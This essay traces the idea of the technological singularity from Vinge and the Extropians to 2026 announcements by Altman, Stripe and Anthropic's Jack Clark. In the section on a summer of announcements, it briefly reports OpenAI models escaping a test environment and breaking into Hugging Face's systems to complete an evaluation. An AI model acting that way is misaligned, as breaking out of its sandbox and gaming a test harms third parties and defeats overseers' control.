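In 2026 several people announced that they were living in the singularity. According to The Blaze's *This company just bet billions on the singularity happening this year* (2026), Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, opened a conference on 29 April by calling it "day 119 of the singularity", counting from 1 January. Collison apparently meant something different by the word than Vinge did, since Vinge thought the world after the singularity would be unintelligible to anyone who hadn't raised their own intelligence, and none of these people had.

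### From a barrier to a cause

The Extropians, whose email list carried much of the early argument about Vinge's idea, wanted to use technology to escape human limits, including death. In 1991 one of them, known as Mark Plus, coined the word "Singularitarian" for someone who believes in the concept of a singularity. The word later came to mean an activist who tries to bring one about. Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the activists' creed in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), writing that a Singularitarian considers the singularity possible, beneficial and not mystical, and works towards it.

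This already differed from Vinge's idea of a wall beyond which nothing can be known, because predicting that an event will benefit the world requires knowing something about what follows it. Bostrom had complained in 1998 that people who made unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity were creating "a mental block".

In 2000 Yudkowsky also co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. At first he wanted to speed up the singularity, but within eight months he had begun to worry that a highly intelligent machine wouldn't automatically be benevolent, and he started working on how to build a benevolent one. From 2006 to 2012 the institute ran the Singularity Summits, public conferences where both enthusiasts such as Kurzweil and sceptics spoke. Kurzweil also helped to found Singularity University, which opened in 2009 at a NASA research centre in Silicon Valley.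 Despite its name, it isn't an ordinary university and mostly teaches executives and entrepreneurs about fast-changing technologies.

At the end of 2012 Singularity University took over the Summit, and the institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion, it said, between the two organizations. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) early in 2013, but its staff hadn't changed their minds about superhuman machines.

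Researchers had other reasons for dropping the word. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that people had used the word confusedly in many senses, and that it had picked up almost millenarian associations with technological utopia. He preferred "intelligence explosion", which refers to a single process. So the people who worried most about superhuman machines had largely stopped using the word ten years before company executives started. The executives use it more as Kurzweil did. He had defined the singularity as a "period", so people could be living in it.

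### The Rapture and the Spike

The physicist and novelist David Brin explained why the idea of the singularity sounds millenarian in his comment on Vinge at Hanson's 1998 symposium. For most of history, he wrote, people had tried to reach a higher state through prayer, moral behaviour or mental discipline. In the last century, some had begun to seek it through knowledge and skill instead, which he called techno-transcendentalism. His examples included Marxists, Freudians, eugenicists, designers of space colonies, and the nuclear power enthusiasts of the 1950s who promised energy too cheap to meter.

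Brin still believed a singularity was very likely, partly because "The alternative is simply too awful to accept." He thought weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that only a rapid growth in wisdom could save everyone. Although this is a good reason to want a singularity, it is weak evidence that one will happen.

Kelly makes a closer comparison on The Technium, between the singularity and the Rapture. Some Christians expect Jesus to return soon and lift believers into immortality without their having to die, giving them repaired bodies and minds full of wisdom. Kurzweil predicts much the same for anyone who can stay alive until the 2040s. The novelist Ken MacLeod called this hope "the rapture for nerds", and the name has stuck.

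Kelly adds that some critics call the singularity "the Spike" to hint at the apocalypse. But Damien Broderick, author of *The Spike*, said the name describes how the curve of technology looks on a graph. He regretted that the dates expected for the singularity fell so close to those of religious prophecies.

The singularity seems to resemble the Rapture most closely in the idea that some people are cut off. At the Rapture, everyone is either taken or left behind, all at once, and those left behind can't follow. Good's argument about machines that design better machines doesn't need any such division. The machines in the story may have come from engineering and the clean break from a much older source, though nobody has shown this.

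Even if they did, the forecast could still be right. People told stories about flying for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane, and those stories weren't evidence for or against aeroplanes working. Kurzweil answers the religious comparison by pointing to decades of data on computing. A critic who thinks the data don't support his conclusion has to explain why, as Kelly did with the countdown chart.

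But the resemblance is a good reason to look for wishful thinking, and at least one kind is easy to test. Kelly suggested that forecasters tend to place the singularity just within their own expected lifetimes. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala checked 95 predictions of human-level artificial intelligence and found no such pattern. However, more than a third of the predictions put it 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made.

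Sandberg worried less about the hope than about the habit of mind that comes with it. He lamented that the idea "fits in too well with our memetic receptors", meaning that our minds take to it too easily. He warned that saying "nothing can be known" ends a discussion much as "the will of God" does, and he thought that people who see the singularity as destiny come to feel helpless. People who say it has already begun at least leave the discussion open, because others can look around and check the claim.

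### Past the event horizon

Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started. He added that things were so far "much less weird" than one might expect.

Vinge compared the singularity to a black hole because so little information gets out. Altman kept only the idea of a point of no return that a traveller may cross without noticing. He wrote that most of the path ahead "is now lit, and the dark areas are receding fast", which is nearly the opposite of a future that can't be seen. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon*, took him to mean the point at which artificial intelligence begins to improve itself. Altman was a little more careful, saying that researchers were using artificial intelligence to speed up their own work and calling this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

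He admits that it is hard to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035. But he expects them to get used to each discovery, because "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", the minimum that everyone takes for granted. He says progress looks vertical ahead and flat behind, "but it's one smooth curve". A smooth exponential looks the same from every point, so if he is right, it is hard to see where on the curve the event horizon could have been.

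Altman also imagines how a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would see us. The farmer would say that many of us have "fake jobs" and are playing games to entertain ourselves, since we have plenty of food and unimaginable luxuries. He would be partly right, because most modern work doesn't keep anyone from starving in the short term. He would miss the point of an insurance clerk's job, but she could start to explain it by asking what he did the year his barn burned down. Altman's example shows people disagreeing about what matters, and a conversation of a few hours could resolve much of that disagreement.

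Altman then looks a thousand years ahead. He hopes the jobs of that time would seem very fake to us, and has "no doubt" that they will feel important and satisfying to the people doing them. This is a remarkably confident forecast of how people will feel a thousand years past the event horizon, and it assumes that people will still exist and have jobs. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when by default it clearly would not be.

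In one of his nearer-term forecasts, Altman wrote that 2026 would probably bring systems that can "figure out novel insights", and the mathematics that OpenAI published in October 2026 seems to qualify. This is only slight evidence against a strong limit on foresight, because the forecast covered just sixteen months and was partly a plan, since Altman was running the company that built the system.

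### A summer of announcements

By July 2026 Altman was making the claim without a metaphor. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said on the podcast *Relentless*. "This is the moment." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reports that he and his colleagues used to discuss the idea over lunch "in a very not-serious way".

A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while trying to complete an evaluation. Elon Musk replied "We are in the Singularity" to a post about recent advances that included the break-in (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Musk didn't say what he meant by "singularity".

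News reports defined the singularity in their own ways. ABC News called it the threshold at which the technology can improve itself. In Fortune, Quiroz-Gutierrez defined it as the arrival of artificial intelligence that surpasses humans. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity* (2026) defined it as the point at which progress accelerates beyond people's ability to reliably predict or control it. The article also warned that Altman's remark did not confirm that OpenAI had built a machine that could improve itself endlessly. Brian Jackson, an analyst, told Fortune that a singularity would require machines that escape control, set their own goals and sustain themselves. The OpenAI models had crossed a boundary, but they were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

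A machine could meet any of these definitions and still be perfectly understandable. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, alarmed people because the models got out, but their motive was as easy to follow as that of a student who steals the answers to an exam.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had been more cautious in May, when he placed humanity in the "foothills" of the singularity. Someone in the foothills hasn't reached the mountain but can usually see it, so this metaphor also leaves out the wall. Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI* reports that Hassabis thought artificial intelligence could have a hundred times the impact of the Industrial Revolution. It also reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had recently dismissed talk of the singularity as speculation.

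### Counting firms and dollars

In an August letter to investors, Patrick Collison, his brother John and a colleague explained why Stripe had "decided" that the singularity began on 1 January. The company had seen a large change in long-run trends, such as a huge rise in the rate at which people started firms. They call "singularity" a "fuzzy and perhaps already overworked term" and distinguish their use of it from "millenarian forecasts" (Stripe, 2026).

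This is close to Hanson's sense of the word, a sudden jump in the rate of growth. But Hanson was describing the whole economy, and he expected the next jump to bring a doubling time of weeks or months. Stripe's net revenue rose by 41 per cent in a year, a rate that would double it in about two years. Most of the leading young artificial intelligence companies also use Stripe, so its figures would rise sharply in an investment boom even if little else in the economy had changed.

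Stripe says being a private company is a growing advantage in "the vicissitudes of the singularity", and Primack and Lawler (2026), in *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun*, inferred that any plan to sell shares to the public was on indefinite hold. In *The silicon god delusion*, a newsletter from the Financial Times's Alphaville blog, ftav recalled a time when people would have sent for a priest and a doctor if a chief executive talked like this. ftav objected that Stripe's letter discusses the singularity only in terms of company formation, pointed out that the effects of artificial intelligence on productivity and employment were so far barely visible, and wondered whether many of the new firms would have any customers.

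Stripe's claim about foresight is weaker than Vinge's. It says that the world is "becoming harder to predict" and that nobody can know "with specificity" how artificial intelligence will reshape it, but an entrepreneur in 1900 could have said the same about electricity. Stripe also finds it useful to think about a world economy of a quadrillion dollars, roughly ten times today's, and to list what stands in the way, an exercise that someone who believed in Vinge's wall wouldn't attempt.

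Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the fullest account of what has supposedly begun when he spoke to finance officials at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank in Bangkok on 17 October. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* quotes him as saying that this year had brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun". He meant a loop in which better machines help people make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology, and that technology lets people build better machines. He thought each human scientist would come to supervise hundreds or thousands of artificial experts.

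Clark described an extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists in which American output rises from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. If none of that rise is inflation, output would grow 43 per cent in four years and, at that rate, double in just under eight. That would be astonishing for a rich country, but only about twice as fast as industrial-era growth in Hanson's table. The start of the industrial era multiplied the growth rate by about 60.

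Clark came closer than the others to a claim about understanding. Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026) quotes his warning that the acceleration "will feel confusing and disorienting". But people can recover from confusion, and Clark was asking governments to write "unusual and serious rules" within a few years, which makes sense only if they can partly foresee the rules' effects. In May, Clark had also published a short story in *Import AI 458* (2026) in which he tries to imagine a good singularity, the kind of story John W. Campbell had told Vinge nobody could write.

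### A normal technology

In April 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, published an essay called "AI as Normal Technology". They argue that AI's effects will probably take decades, because people and organisations change slowly even when inventions arrive quickly. They don't mean that the effects will be small, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

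Their best example is the electric factory. Owners who replaced a big steam engine with a big electric motor gained very little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then rearrange the building around the flow of work and retrain the workers. These changes took nearly forty years. Similarly, a hospital with an excellent diagnostic program has to decide who is responsible when the program is wrong, and a faster program doesn't speed up that decision.

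Altman has an argument that answers this, though he wasn't replying to Narayanan and Kapoor. If people built the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and those robots could then dig up minerals, drive trucks and run factories to make more robots, growth would no longer have to wait for existing organisations to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that machines will bypass people so easily. The barely visible effects on productivity fit their view, but they also fit Altman's, because a self-reinforcing process can have little visible effect in its early years.

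The two sides hold similar views on whether people will be cut off from their predecessors. Altman expects people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes, and Narayanan and Kapoor presumably do too. They disagree more sharply about machines that nobody has built yet. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an article with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman machines arrive within a few years. Both groups agreed that artificial intelligence would remain a normal technology until machines could match the best people at nearly everything, and that such machines would not be normal if deployed soon.

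### Has the wall turned out not to be there?

Vinge claimed only that a world with strongly superhuman minds would be unintelligible to people without them. Altman wrote in 2025 that humanity was "close to building" superintelligence, and when he announced the singularity a year later, he didn't say that superintelligence had been built. Even if people can recognise the singularity from inside and describe it on a podcast, that doesn't show Vinge was wrong about what happens once such minds exist.

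In 1993, Vinge described something like the present. He expected that as the singularity approached, machines would take over higher and higher levels of work and the most radical ideas would become commonplace very quickly. Altman makes almost the same observation, that wonders become routine, but he is describing the singularity itself. So they could agree about what is happening in 2026 and disagree only about whether to call it the singularity or the approach to one.

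The word has therefore mostly come to mean a period in which machines help to improve machines and the economy changes unusually fast. None of the people who announced its arrival claimed that the future was unknowable, so their statements neither support nor refute Vinge's claim that it would be. Clark's evidence that research is speeding up, for example, doesn't show whether people will understand the results.

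The people making these announcements are also unusual observers. Vinge's friend in robotics said the new world would be intelligible to anyone "riding the curve of increasing intelligence". Altman and Clark see new models months before the public does, so they are about as close to riding that curve as anyone with an ordinary brain can be. Their confidence is weak evidence of how the same years look to an insurance clerk whose office has just replaced half her department.
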